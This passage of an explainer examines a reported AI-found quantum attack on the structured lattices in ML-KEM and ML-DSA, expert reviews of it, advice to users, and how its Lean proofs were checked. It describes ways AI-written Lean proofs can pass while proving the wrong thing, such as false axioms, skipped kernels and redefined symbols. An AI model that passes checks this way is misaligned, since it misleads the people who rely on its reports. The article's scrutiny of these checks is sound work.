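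As an example with invented constants, suppose that at rank 2 the best earlier attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and the new one takes 2^(20·(log₂ n)²). At a degree of 256, log₂ n is 8, so the exponents are 64 for the earlier attack and 1,280 for the new one, and the new attack is much slower. At a degree of 65,536, the exponents are 16,384 and 5,120, and the new attack is much faster. The two attacks would take the same number of steps at a degree just below 16,384, where each would need more than 2^3800.

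To include the rank k, suppose the 20 is really 5k², which equals 20 when k is 2. Suppose also that the exponent of the earlier attack depends on the total number of unknowns, so n/4 is really nk/8. These formulas are invented too.

| Degree n | Rank k | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 2^64 | 2^1280 |
| 256 | 3 | 2^96 | 2^2880 |
| 256 | 4 | 2^128 | 2^5120 |
| 512 | 2 | 2^128 | 2^1620 |
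| 16,384 | 2 | 2^4096 | 2^3920 |
| 65,536 | 2 | 2^16384 | 2^5120 |

A designer who starts with a degree of 256 and a rank of 2 can double the number of unknowns by doubling either the degree or the rank. Either change raises the exponent of the earlier attack from 64 to 128. For the new attack, doubling the degree raises the exponent only from 1,280 to 1,620, while doubling the rank raises it to 5,120.

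CIRG makes the same point without numbers. If someone scaled up the standards by increasing the degree, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead kept the degree fixed for practical reasons, such as being able to use the same code for multiplying polynomials at every security level.

FN-DSA does increase the degree, from 512 in its smaller version to 1,024 in its larger one, so a fixed degree does not protect it. Its safety from this attack depends on both degrees being far below the sizes at which the attack becomes competitive. With the invented constants for rank 2, the exponents at a degree of 1,024 would be 256 for the earlier attack and 2,000 for the new one.

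The crossing point also depends heavily on the constants. If the 20 in the example were a 1, the new attack would take 2^64 steps at a degree of 256 and a rank of 2, the same as the earlier one. The expression n^(O(log n)) omits the constant, so it would be the same in either case. It is therefore not enough to determine whether ML-KEM is safe, which also requires an estimate of how much computation the attack needs at real sizes.

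CIRG made such an estimate after using AI models to help optimize the attack. It concluded that, even under assumptions that favor the attacker, 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to attack the smallest versions of the standards, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. CIRG gave that figure only to convey a sense of scale. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported it as a number with 302 digits, the length of 2^1000 when written out.

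A machine that had performed a billion billion operations every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2^118 by now, far fewer than even 2^1000. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes the running times as longer than the life of the galaxy, which greatly understates them. For comparison, AES-128, the benchmark for ML-KEM-512, has 2^128 possible keys.

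The operations are also quantum. CIRG notes that large-scale quantum computation requires far more resources than ordinary computation of comparable scale, so the attack compares less favorably with earlier ones than it does by exponent alone.

This kind of estimate applies to one algorithm, with the optimizations that people and models have found so far. It doesn't set a lower limit on the resources a better algorithm would need.

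### The case for unstructured lattices

The other three papers concern unstructured lattices, and according to CIRG, their results strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography based on unstructured lattices. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, named ML-KEM and ML-DSA just before writing that the three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption systems. This blurs the distinction between the two kinds of lattice, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, the kind the first paper attacks.

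This foundation consists largely of theorems that connect one problem to another. A cryptographic key is random, so a designer needs a problem that is hard for almost every random key. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that, with suitable parameters, any method that solves random LWE problems can be turned into a quantum algorithm that finds fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the most difficult ones. So if even one family of lattices resists quantum computers, random LWE problems do too.

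This theorem is useful as a check on the design because it rules out a weakness in random LWE problems that lattices in general lack. Designers do not use it to choose key sizes, because the conversion loses too much efficiency to guarantee anything at the sizes people use. Results that strengthen the theorem make an unexpected collapse in LWE's security less likely, but they do not show how many operations it would take to break a particular key.

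Similar theorems for structured lattices connect Module-LWE to the problem of finding short vectors in module lattices. They support the security of Module-LWE only if that problem is hard. If a quantum computer can solve Module-LWE quickly at large degrees, then by the same theorems it can also quickly find short vectors in module lattices, wherever the theorems' conditions are met. The theorems remain true, but they are no longer a reason for confidence in that range. Nobody has found a comparable algorithm for unstructured lattices, so Regev's theorem is still a reason for confidence in those.

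Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on mainstream systems with unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on either structured or unstructured lattices. CIRG considered the failed attacks and the new theorems together to be "meaningful evidence" that mainstream systems with unstructured lattices can resist quantum computers.

A failed search is more informative when the same searchers succeeded elsewhere, as they did here with structured lattices. How informative it is also depends on how hard they tried. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they attempted, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they put into each. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the failed search for an attack on unstructured lattices was long and varied or brief.

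Schemes based on unstructured lattices also have to send more data, which is why NIST's main standards avoid them. FrodoKEM, the best-known scheme of this kind, needs about 31 kilobytes for a key exchange, roughly 14 times as much as ML-KEM-768 at the same security level. The extra data would matter for a web server that handles thousands of new connections a second, but an organization protecting a small number of long-lived secrets might accept it.

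### Confidence in structured lattices

Anthropic said the findings lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Otto describes the change as slight, and the company still calls ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of "the strongest public key algorithms available." Anthropic also tested whether the method could be extended into a practical threat to widely used schemes, and *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that it could not.

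The tests can show that Anthropic did not find an extension, but not that none exists. CIRG expects the attack to improve but left open whether the NIST standards would become easier to break.

Ryan, who was outside the review group, took a similar position, answering "not yet" when addressing whether the result breaks the standards. Ryan thinks the standards still have solid foundations but that cryptographers should reassess the strength of their keys, which will take weeks or months. Ryan treats the algorithm as a new line of attack whose limits nobody has yet worked out.

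These judgements agree about the present and differ mainly in how much they cover the future. Lower long-term confidence seems justified, because the attack exploits the kind of algebraic structure that the standards use. Their small degree, their rank above 1 and the large constants in the attack's running time still protect ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Researchers have had only weeks to study how far they can reduce those constants, compared with years for the general attacks on lattices.

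A large reduction in the resources an attack needs at degree 256 would be more worrying than a better asymptotic formula. So would much slower growth in those resources as the rank increases, since the designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA add security by increasing the rank. An improvement that helped only at degrees in the thousands would interest mathematicians but would not affect the security of the standards.

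### Advice to users

Anthropic and CIRG recommend continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. A quantum computer could break the older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, with far fewer resources than the new attack would need. An organization that delayed its move because of Anthropic's paper would keep using methods with a known weakness to avoid a theoretical one. Dille and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption*, reported that industry experts saw the findings as a reason to move faster.

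Ryan advises operators of systems that already use ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA to do nothing for now. Replacing keys or changing settings in a hurry can introduce mistakes, which Ryan considers a greater danger to confidentiality than the new algorithm. In the longer term, Ryan advises operators to prepare to switch to a new key size or a different scheme if the standards bodies ask them to.

CIRG recommends that adopters of the standards choose the highest security level each application can support. For key agreement, that means ML-KEM-1024, whose higher rank adds protection against the earlier attacks and should also increase the resources the new one requires.

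Anthropic and CIRG also favor hybrids, which combine two schemes, and CIRG specifies that the schemes should have different mathematical foundations. The usual hybrid on the web pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. The elliptic curve is useful if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer. It would not help much against a practical version of the new attack, because anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run the attack could also break the elliptic curve with Shor's algorithm.

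Protecting against that possibility requires a second post-quantum scheme. For key agreement, it could be HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes. For signatures, it could be SLH-DSA, which is based on hash functions, the tools computers use to make short fingerprints of files. The extra protection takes up space, since the smallest SLH-DSA signatures are 7,856 bytes long, compared with 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44.

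The remaining recommendation is to build systems in which one scheme can easily replace another, which engineers call cryptographic agility. Browsers and web servers already have much of this agility, because they negotiate a method at the start of each connection and a software update can remove a method from the list. A device with its signature check built into a chip may have none, and some of these devices stay in use for decades. Agility matters more after Anthropic's paper, since it lets people use ML-KEM now without relying on structured lattices to stay secure.

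CIRG strongly urged NIST and other standards bodies to prioritize standardizing more public-key systems with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. Users can't act on much of the other advice until this happens, because a hybrid or a quick replacement needs a second scheme that software makers are willing to support.

Two days after the papers appeared, the US National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Chowdhary reported that Anthropic's lattice results had contributed to this advice. But *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) treats the lattice papers as separate from the discoveries in the statement, which were not made public, and Anthropic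 and OpenAI said on 5 December that the two are unrelated.

The advice to hurry surprised the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), he noted that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. That is a good argument for hybrids, which let an organization adopt a new scheme while keeping the protection of an older one. Cloudflare (2026) nevertheless moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, and said that AI-accelerated research had made the change more urgent.

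NIST had not commented when Ryan wrote on 1 December that it was the body best equipped to say what the results mean for the standards. It published a statement two days later, but as Soghoian observed, the statement names no algorithms and gives no technical details. Users therefore still have no official estimate of how much the new attack, or a plausible improvement to it, should change the strength they assign to each version of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

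## What Claude did and what people did

Anthropic credits an AI model with the mathematics in the four papers but has published little about how the model found it or what people contributed. The company gave much more detail in July about the attacks on HAWK and AES. Two other recent results by its models show how much the division of work between people and AI can vary.

### Anthropic's account

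The papers are on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic states in the introductory page, called a README, that "an internal research Claude model" discovered the results and that AI models wrote the formal proofs, according to News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). News Wire is a New Zealand site that brands itself as AI-powered. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption*, gives the same account. Both reports repeat what Anthropic said, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

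Otto adds that the research was part of Anthropic's effort to test what its AI systems can do, and refers to unreleased Claude models in the plural. One model may have found the results while others wrote the formal proofs, which would fit both descriptions.

The public cannot use the model that made the discovery, as the mathematician Steven Galbraith of the University of Auckland pointed out to Ilanko (2026) in *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity*. Outsiders therefore can't test it on the same problem. Anthropic also used an internal model to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is unclear whether that was the model used for the lattice papers.

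People at Anthropic evidently chose cryptography as a field to test. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to find weaknesses early enough for defenders to act. It is less clear who chose the particular problems. A researcher might have asked for a quantum attack on module lattices, or for anything new about lattice cryptography, or Claude might have picked the problems from a longer list. Any of these could have led to one attack and three papers in favor of unstructured lattices.

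It is also unclear who wrote the text of the papers. The main paper alone is 283 pages long, according to Galbraith. Anthropic's statement covers the discovery and the formal proofs, but not who wrote the ordinary mathematical prose. CIRG, Otto and Faisal all describe the papers without naming an author.

Someone revised the main paper's title before publication. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a leaked earlier version in a blog post hours before the release (Aaronson (2026), *Now It Can Be Told*). The earlier title specified lattices "of small rank". The final title drops that detail and adds "Galactic" at the start, which makes it much clearer that the attack is impractical. A person or a model could have made that change.

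Otto and Faisal report that Anthropic shared its findings with outside cryptographers on 16 November, but neither describes what the company's own researchers had checked by then. They may have read every page or relied mostly on the formal proofs. It is also unclear from News Wire's summary of the company's statement whether people, models or both tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat. If one model tried for a few hours, its failure would be much weaker evidence that the method can't be extended than if specialists using many models had tried for several weeks.

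### How others divided the credit

Journalists and researchers differed in whom they credited with the discovery. Reuters, as quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), referred to an algorithm that Anthropic had developed. In *Anthropic Used Claude to Discover a New Cryptographic Attack Method*, Fike (2026) wrote that the company's AI had helped researchers discover something new. Faisal's headline says that Claude found the weakness, but the article's first sentence says that Claude helped find it. Aaronson wrote that "the AI" had discovered the algorithm.

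Saying that Claude "helped" implies that people were also looking for the algorithm and may have supplied some of the ideas, while saying that Claude "discovered" it implies that the main ideas came from the model. The different descriptions probably reflect habits of wording more than different evidence, since Anthropic had published so little about the process.

Anthropic's own wording also varies. It credits a model with discovering the lattice results in the README, but the joint statement about the separate, undisclosed weaknesses says "researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI" found them while testing unreleased models. People may have done more of the work in the second case, or the two companies may just have preferred a different phrase.

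### What Anthropic disclosed in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says Claude worked "mostly autonomously" on the July results for HAWK and AES, a phrase that can cover considerable human involvement. One researcher worked with Claude on the HAWK attack over a week. For AES, another researcher built a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working. Anthropic says Claude then found the attack without further help.

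Anthropic also published prompts from the work, which the programmer Willison (2026) thought were the best part of the article. In the messages Willison quotes, the researcher proposes the seven-round version of AES-128 as a target and insists on beating the existing attacks. In another, the researcher writes "no we don't want to change the targets". None of the quoted messages contains a cryptographic idea. But Claude had at first seen little point in attacking AES, so it might never have found the attack without this pressure.

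Claude also nearly missed the HAWK attack. Several copies of the model were working together as agents, and one tried to dismiss the crucial idea as infeasible, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. A second agent then found a way to make the idea work. If the researcher had used only the first agent, the project might have ended as another failed attempt on HAWK.

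Much less of this information is public for the lattice papers:

| Detail | HAWK and AES attacks, July | Lattice papers, as of 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | An internal research model, not named |
| Time | 60 hours for HAWK, about a week for AES | Not reported |
| Computing | About $100,000 for HAWK, about a billion tokens for AES | Not reported |
| Prompts | Published | Not reported |
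| Researcher's part | Mostly project management for HAWK; building the scaffold and setting the target for AES | Not reported |
| Failed directions | Some described | Only the overall outcome |

Galbraith noted that there were no figures for the project's length or computing cost. The entry for failed directions refers to searches, such as those on unstructured lattices, that Anthropic said had found no better attack. It doesn't describe the methods Claude tried. Anthropic could fill several of these gaps by giving the details of attempts and effort that CIRG requested.

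The date of the discovery is missing too. Claude must have found the results by 16 November, when Anthropic shared them, but possibly days or months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines, but this applies to the undisclosed weaknesses. The mathematics of the lattice attack is public, and only the history of the project is missing.

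### Why the missing details matter

The result is weaker evidence of the model's ability if many other attempts failed. Suppose each attempt at an open problem costs $100,000, about as much as the HAWK attack. A new result would then cost $200,000 on average if half of all attempts succeed, but $5 million if one in fifty does. A model with the higher success rate would be far more useful to an attacker or a defender, but outsiders couldn't tell which rate was the true one if the company published only its successes.

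The prompts matter because a short hint can contribute more to a proof than a long calculation. Specialists already knew that the quantum methods for ideal lattices stopped working beyond rank 1. A researcher who only asked Claude to get past that limit would have posed a well-known question and left Claude to find the answer. One who also suggested which mathematical tools to combine would have supplied part of the answer, but could still truthfully say that Claude had worked out the proof.

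People can also give a model hints by selecting among its results. If a researcher reads ten of a model's ideas and asks it to continue with the most promising one, the researcher has guided the search, even though the model produced every idea. In the HAWK project, another agent did some of this selecting. For the lattice papers, the public record does not show who or what chose which ideas to pursue.

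### The 3SUM and shortest-paths proof

In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof about two basic problems in computer science, and two academics then improved it. The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The list −7, −2, 3, 4, 9 does, because −7 + 3 + 4 = 0. The second, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

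Simple methods solve 3SUM in about n² steps for a list of n numbers and APSP in about n³ steps for a network of n points. Computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), posted on 5 October, by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

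Like the lattice attack, the 3SUM result has little practical value. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent reduces the number of steps by only about 1%, before counting any extra work the method requires. It would halve the number of steps only if the list had about 2^1250 numbers.

Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that the model had produced the proof and that the two authors had simplified and strengthened it. Because she worked on the proof, her account is better evidence of who did what than news reports based on a company's announcement.

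The simplification was itself a contribution, because a correct proof can still be too long or awkward for other researchers to learn from easily. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had this problem, and outside mathematicians had to help produce a clearer version. It is unclear whether anyone did similar work on the 283-page lattice paper before it appeared.

### The invariant subspace proof

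People had a smaller reported role in a paper that Anthropic posted on 2 December, two days after the lattice papers. It settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, which transform a space while keeping straight lines through the origin straight. Spinning a globe is a simple example. Points on the axis stay on the axis, and points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane, so the axis and the plane are called invariant subspaces.

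The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed subspace, other than the whole space and the single point at the origin, that it maps into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers. The paper is signed by Claude and is only five pages long, so a specialist can study the whole argument much more easily than the one in the main lattice paper.

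An internal Anthropic model found the original proof in both cases, but one paper lists two people as authors and the other lists Claude. A byline can reflect who improved the proof, who takes responsibility for it or what a company wants to emphasize. So even a clear list of authors on the lattice papers would not establish how people and Claude divided the work.

### What "Claude discovered it" means

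The most reasonable reading of Anthropic's statement is that a Claude model came up with the main mathematical ideas and worked them into proofs. CIRG's assessment supports the claim that the attack is new, but the group did not investigate who or what found it, so the public has only Anthropic's word that Claude did.

Anthropic sells access to Claude and benefits when people think highly of its abilities, so the claim calls for some caution. But it fits the models' other recent results. Vassilevska Williams, who has direct knowledge of the 3SUM proof, credits an Anthropic model with a comparably ambitious discovery. The July prompts also show a model finding new attacks while the researcher's messages mostly kept it on task. A stronger model could plausibly have done the same with lattices.

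The statement credits Claude, but people contributed too. Anthropic's staff trained the model, decided to test it on cryptography, and arranged for outside experts to see the results. They may also have chosen the problem, rejected weak ideas or told the model to keep going, as they did in July. The model was an unreleased member of the Claude family, so the statement doesn't imply that anyone with a Claude subscription could have made the discovery.

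Anthropic's statement also doesn't establish that the discovery was quick, cheap or repeatable. It is consistent with Claude finding the attack in a weekend on its first attempt, or after months of expensive searching with frequent advice from specialists. The project's logs would help distinguish these possibilities, especially if they included the prompts and failed attempts.

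## How the proofs and the costs were checked

Anthropic published formal proofs in Lean alongside its four papers, so a computer can check that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions. Lean can't check whether the formal theorems match the papers, or whether the attack is as impractical as Anthropic and CIRG believe. People have to judge both, and several cryptographers had two weeks before publication to start.

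### How a Lean check works

The author of a formal proof, whether a person or a model, first states the theorem in code. A simple example is that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)
```

The assumptions come before the last colon, and the conclusion comes after it. Here, the assumptions are that a and b are natural numbers and that both are even. The proof uses the names ha and hb to refer to the assumptions.

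In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. To prove that 6 is even, for example, it is enough to supply the number 3 and the fact that 3 + 3 = 6. A proof of the theorem above is a recipe for producing this kind of evidence. It takes a number r with r + r = a and a number s with s + s = b, and returns r + s along with a proof that (r + s) + (r + s) = a + b, which follows from rearranging the sum. People and models usually write short commands, called tactics, which Lean expands into the full object.

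A small program called the kernel then checks every inference in the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The check doesn't depend on how the author found the proof, so a model can guess wrongly thousands of times along the way without making the result less reliable.

Lean can also list the axioms that a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three, and anything else on the list needs an explanation. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that an author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will accept the theorem with a warning. The missing proof then shows up in the list as an extra axiom.

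However, the list leaves out any assumption that is part of the theorem's statement. Suppose a proof about lattices relies on an unproved conjecture in number theory. The conjecture will appear in the list if the author declares it as an axiom, but not if the author puts it before the last colon in the statement, where the example has "a is even". In that case, only someone who reads the statement will notice that the result is conditional. This matters for lattices because earlier quantum algorithms for ideal lattices did rely on number-theoretic assumptions.

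### What Anthropic formalized

Faisal reports that AI models used Lean 4 to formalize 132 main theorems from the papers. This was a large job, since the main lattice paper has 283 pages. Liehr and colleagues, who offer mathematicians a basic set of prompts for having a model formalize a paper, recommend it only for self-contained papers of less than 150 pages.

The repository also contains a file on where the formal version differs from the papers. Some kinds of difference are harmless. For example, if a paper gave a running time of n^(5·log n) and the formal theorem gave n^(6·log n) (both figures are invented), the attack would still be quasi-polynomial. Szeider found such a difference in the Lean version of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Other differences could matter a great deal, such as an extra condition on the modulus or the errors that excluded the versions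 of Module-LWE that cryptographers care about.

Changing the order of a theorem's parts can make it trivial. For example, the statement that for every public key there is a fast program that outputs the secret is always true, because for each key some program simply prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which one. An attacker needs a single fast program that works for every key. The two statements can look much alike in code, and Lean would accept a valid proof of either.

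The meaning of a theorem about a quantum attack also depends on its definitions. The code has to specify what a quantum computer can do in one step and how often the algorithm may fail. If the definition allowed too much work in one step, a slow algorithm could appear fast.

Some of Anthropic's claims are not theorems, so no formal proof could cover them. One is that Claude found no better attack on mainstream systems with unstructured lattices. The attack's cost at degree 256 is a mathematical question, but an asymptotic theorem doesn't answer it. A formal proof could include an explicit constant, but it would normally give only an upper limit on the cost, and the real cost could be much lower.

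### Tests for AI-written Lean code

Eighteen days before the lattice papers appeared, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out questions to ask before trusting a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Xena is the blog of a project that Buzzard started to interest mathematicians in Lean.

A formal statement may not match the informal one. For example, Xena gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, so the mistake would be noticed only when someone tried to prove it and failed.

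Longer statements are harder to check by reading. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. The best evidence that these definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, because a wrongly defined group would probably have made it false and therefore impossible to prove.

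This kind of evidence is weaker for the lattice attack. A mistake in a statement that some algorithm exists could easily make it simpler to prove, for example by allowing a different program for every key.

Formal code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. A paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, has Lean code for only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything.

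Another of Xena's questions is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it when someone runs it. Outsiders can find this difficult to check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the 13 million lines of its Fermat proof, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. The author had first isolated the code from the rest of the computer, since an AI-written program could in theory delete the user's files.

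Code that compiles can still be misleading. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, presents seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. One is an honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the last makes 1 a prime number. Different checks catch the six fakes:

| Trick | Number of files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a false axiom or leaving out a proof | 2 | Listing the axioms |
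| Skipping the kernel | 1 | Running the compiled proof through a kernel again |
| Changing what the symbols mean | 3 | Reading the statement and definitions |

The last three fakes also pass a separate kernel, written in the programming language Rust. A second kernel helps when the first has a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through. Lean's own kernel has had one, and an independently written kernel is unlikely to have the same bug.

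Anthropic has applied at least part of these tests to the lattice papers. It reports that the 132 main theorems compile in Lean, and its file on departures covers how well the formal version matches the papers. No outside expert appears to have published the results of either test by 5 December. Anyone can run the tests because the code is public, but comparing the statements at an hour per theorem would take one person more than three working weeks.

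People can make the comparison without knowing how to write formal proofs. Liehr and colleagues say that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. They taught people in their field to read it with a game. A model produced two formal versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and the players had to find the faulty one.

### DeMillo's objection

On 2 December, Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that "formal correctness does not establish equivalence to every published claim," and linked to Anthropic's file on departures. He added that an asymptotic improvement doesn't imply a practical ability to break encryption, and Anthropic and CIRG both accept this.

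DeMillo has made a version of this argument since 1979, when he, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published an essay on why people believe proofs. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, explaining it to colleagues and using it in other work, and that this process tends to expose errors. A long proof that only a machine reads does not go through this process. DeMillo's blog, Number 10, cites SIFT, a 1980s NASA project in which outside reviewers found gaps in what the formal verification was supposed to have shown.

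Recent evidence supports DeMillo's concern. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean version and found that the two arguments do not correspond. A model writing the Lean version can change the argument until Lean accepts it, and the written proof may then contain a gap that the formal one avoids.

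Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and no computer can solve it in every case. Their result concerns the general problem, so people may still be able to compare a particular theorem with its translation.

The best reply to DeMillo is that the formal proof doesn't need to follow the written one if the final statements match. If Lean accepts a proof of the right theorem from standard axioms, the theorem is true, even if the paper's argument has a gap.

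Anthropic's Fermat proof shows how this can work. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used one AI agent to compare selected parts of the mathematical literature with the Lean code, and a second to challenge the first one's findings. Many intermediate results in the code differed from those in the cited papers. Some applied only to the special curves the proof needs, and others used different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated was an error in the papers or the code. The final statement is only a few lines long and includes the condition missing from Xena's faulty version, that the numbers are greater than 0.

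This reply is less complete for the lattice papers. They have 132 main theorems to compare instead of one, and a statement about quantum algorithms and module lattices needs far more definitions than one about whole numbers and powers. Cryptographers will also want to know more than whether the theorems are true, because they will use the paper's algorithm to estimate the attack's cost or improve it. If the formal proof used a slightly different algorithm, it wouldn't guarantee every step of the one in the paper.

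DeMillo is right that someone has to compare the statements, but this is much less work than checking hundreds of pages of proof by hand. Lean checks the proof's steps, and it would have rejected a faithful formal version of the faulty step in Chen's 2024 algorithm.

### The cryptographers' review

On 16 November, Anthropic shared drafts with several members of CIRG and, according to Otto, with the US government. CIRG has not said which members received them. Some press reports implied that the whole panel did.

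The Cryptography Incident Review Group has 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Two work for companies and the rest for universities or research institutes:

- American universities: Yael Tauman Kalai, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Ryan Williams (MIT); Huijia (Rachel) Lin and Stefano Tessaro (Washington); Daniele Micciancio (UC San Diego); Nadia Heninger (UC San Diego and Inria Saclay); Eran Tromer (Boston University); Justin Thaler (Georgetown and the investment firm a16z); Dan Boneh (Stanford); Chris Peikert (Michigan); Matthew Green (Johns Hopkins); Noah Stephens-Davidowitz (Cornell); Aayush Jain (Carnegie Mellon)
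- Europe and Asia: Phong Nguyen (Inria Paris and ENS); Alessandro Chiesa and Giacomo Fenzi (EPFL in Switzerland); Alexander May (Ruhr University Bochum); Divesh Aggarwal (National University of Singapore)
- Companies: Jonathan Rouach (QEDIT, also ZKProof.org); Vadim Lyubashevsky (IBM Research)

Several of them are leading specialists on lattices. Peikert helped introduce Ring-LWE and worked on one of the earlier quantum algorithms for ideal lattices. Lyubashevsky helped design the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so he knows them very well but has a professional stake in them. Nguyen, May and Heninger are known largely for finding attacks. Williams was already leading the review of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

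CIRG's assessment is mostly about what the attack means for systems in use, which required an estimate of how much computation it would take at the problem sizes used in practice. To estimate this, a cryptographer fixes the size of the problem, such as a degree of 256 and a rank of 2, and counts the operations in each part of the algorithm. Algorithms often have settings that reduce the operations in one part and increase them in another. The estimate should use the best settings available, because an attacker would use them too.

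CIRG used AI models to help with the optimization and the estimate. In its statement, it didn't name the models or show the calculation. It said that the assumptions favored the attacker but didn't list them. In estimates of quantum attacks, such assumptions often include qubits that never make errors and unlimited quantum memory.

Other researchers can't check the estimate line by line without the calculation. But CIRG estimated that the attack needs far more than 2^1000 operations. Even if that estimate were too high by a factor of 2^500, the attack would still need more than 2^500 operations, far more than trying every AES-128 key. An ordinary error is therefore very unlikely to change the conclusion, although a new idea for improving the attack could.

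CIRG did not say that its members had verified the proofs, and it didn't mention the Lean proofs. It called the algorithm Anthropic's "most prominent claim" and attributed the unsuccessful searches for other attacks to the company. But it treated the speedup as real, traced it to the algebraic structure of the lattices, and based its advice to users on it. The members who had the drafts had presumably found no serious error by then. Two weeks is short for a 283-page paper, but specialists had found serious problems in Chen's and Simon's papers in about a week.

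### Reactions since publication

Most early comments discussed the result's importance, and few addressed whether the proofs are correct. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, reported on 30 November that cryptographers considered the result real but theoretical. One of them, Kalai, said it would not threaten today's encryption. Because she belongs to CIRG, her view is not independent of the panel's.

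Aaronson wrote about the result that day, before the paper was available, and said he was assuming it was correct. He also said that many cryptographers had already been briefed, including Charles Hoskinson, who is not a member of CIRG. More specialists may therefore have examined the work than the panel's statement suggests, but they have not published detailed reviews. The day after the release, Ryan still described the speedup as Anthropic's claim.

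By 5 December, nobody appears to have reported an error in the four papers, and Anthropic does not appear to have issued a correction. No outside group had published a full review of the proofs. Five days is too short for the lack of reported errors to mean much on its own, but the Lean proofs make a hidden mathematical mistake much less likely than in an ordinary paper. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code. The most likely problem in the lattice papers is a formal statement that is weaker than the written one, which a reader who knows Lean and lattices could find without working through the whole proof.

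## How Anthropic disclosed the findings

Anthropic showed the lattice papers privately to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published them in full two weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI have also confirmed that a second set of weaknesses exists, but have kept almost everything else about it secret. News of both sets of findings came out in the same week, and for several days the public had no reliable way to tell them apart.

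### The drafts of 16 November

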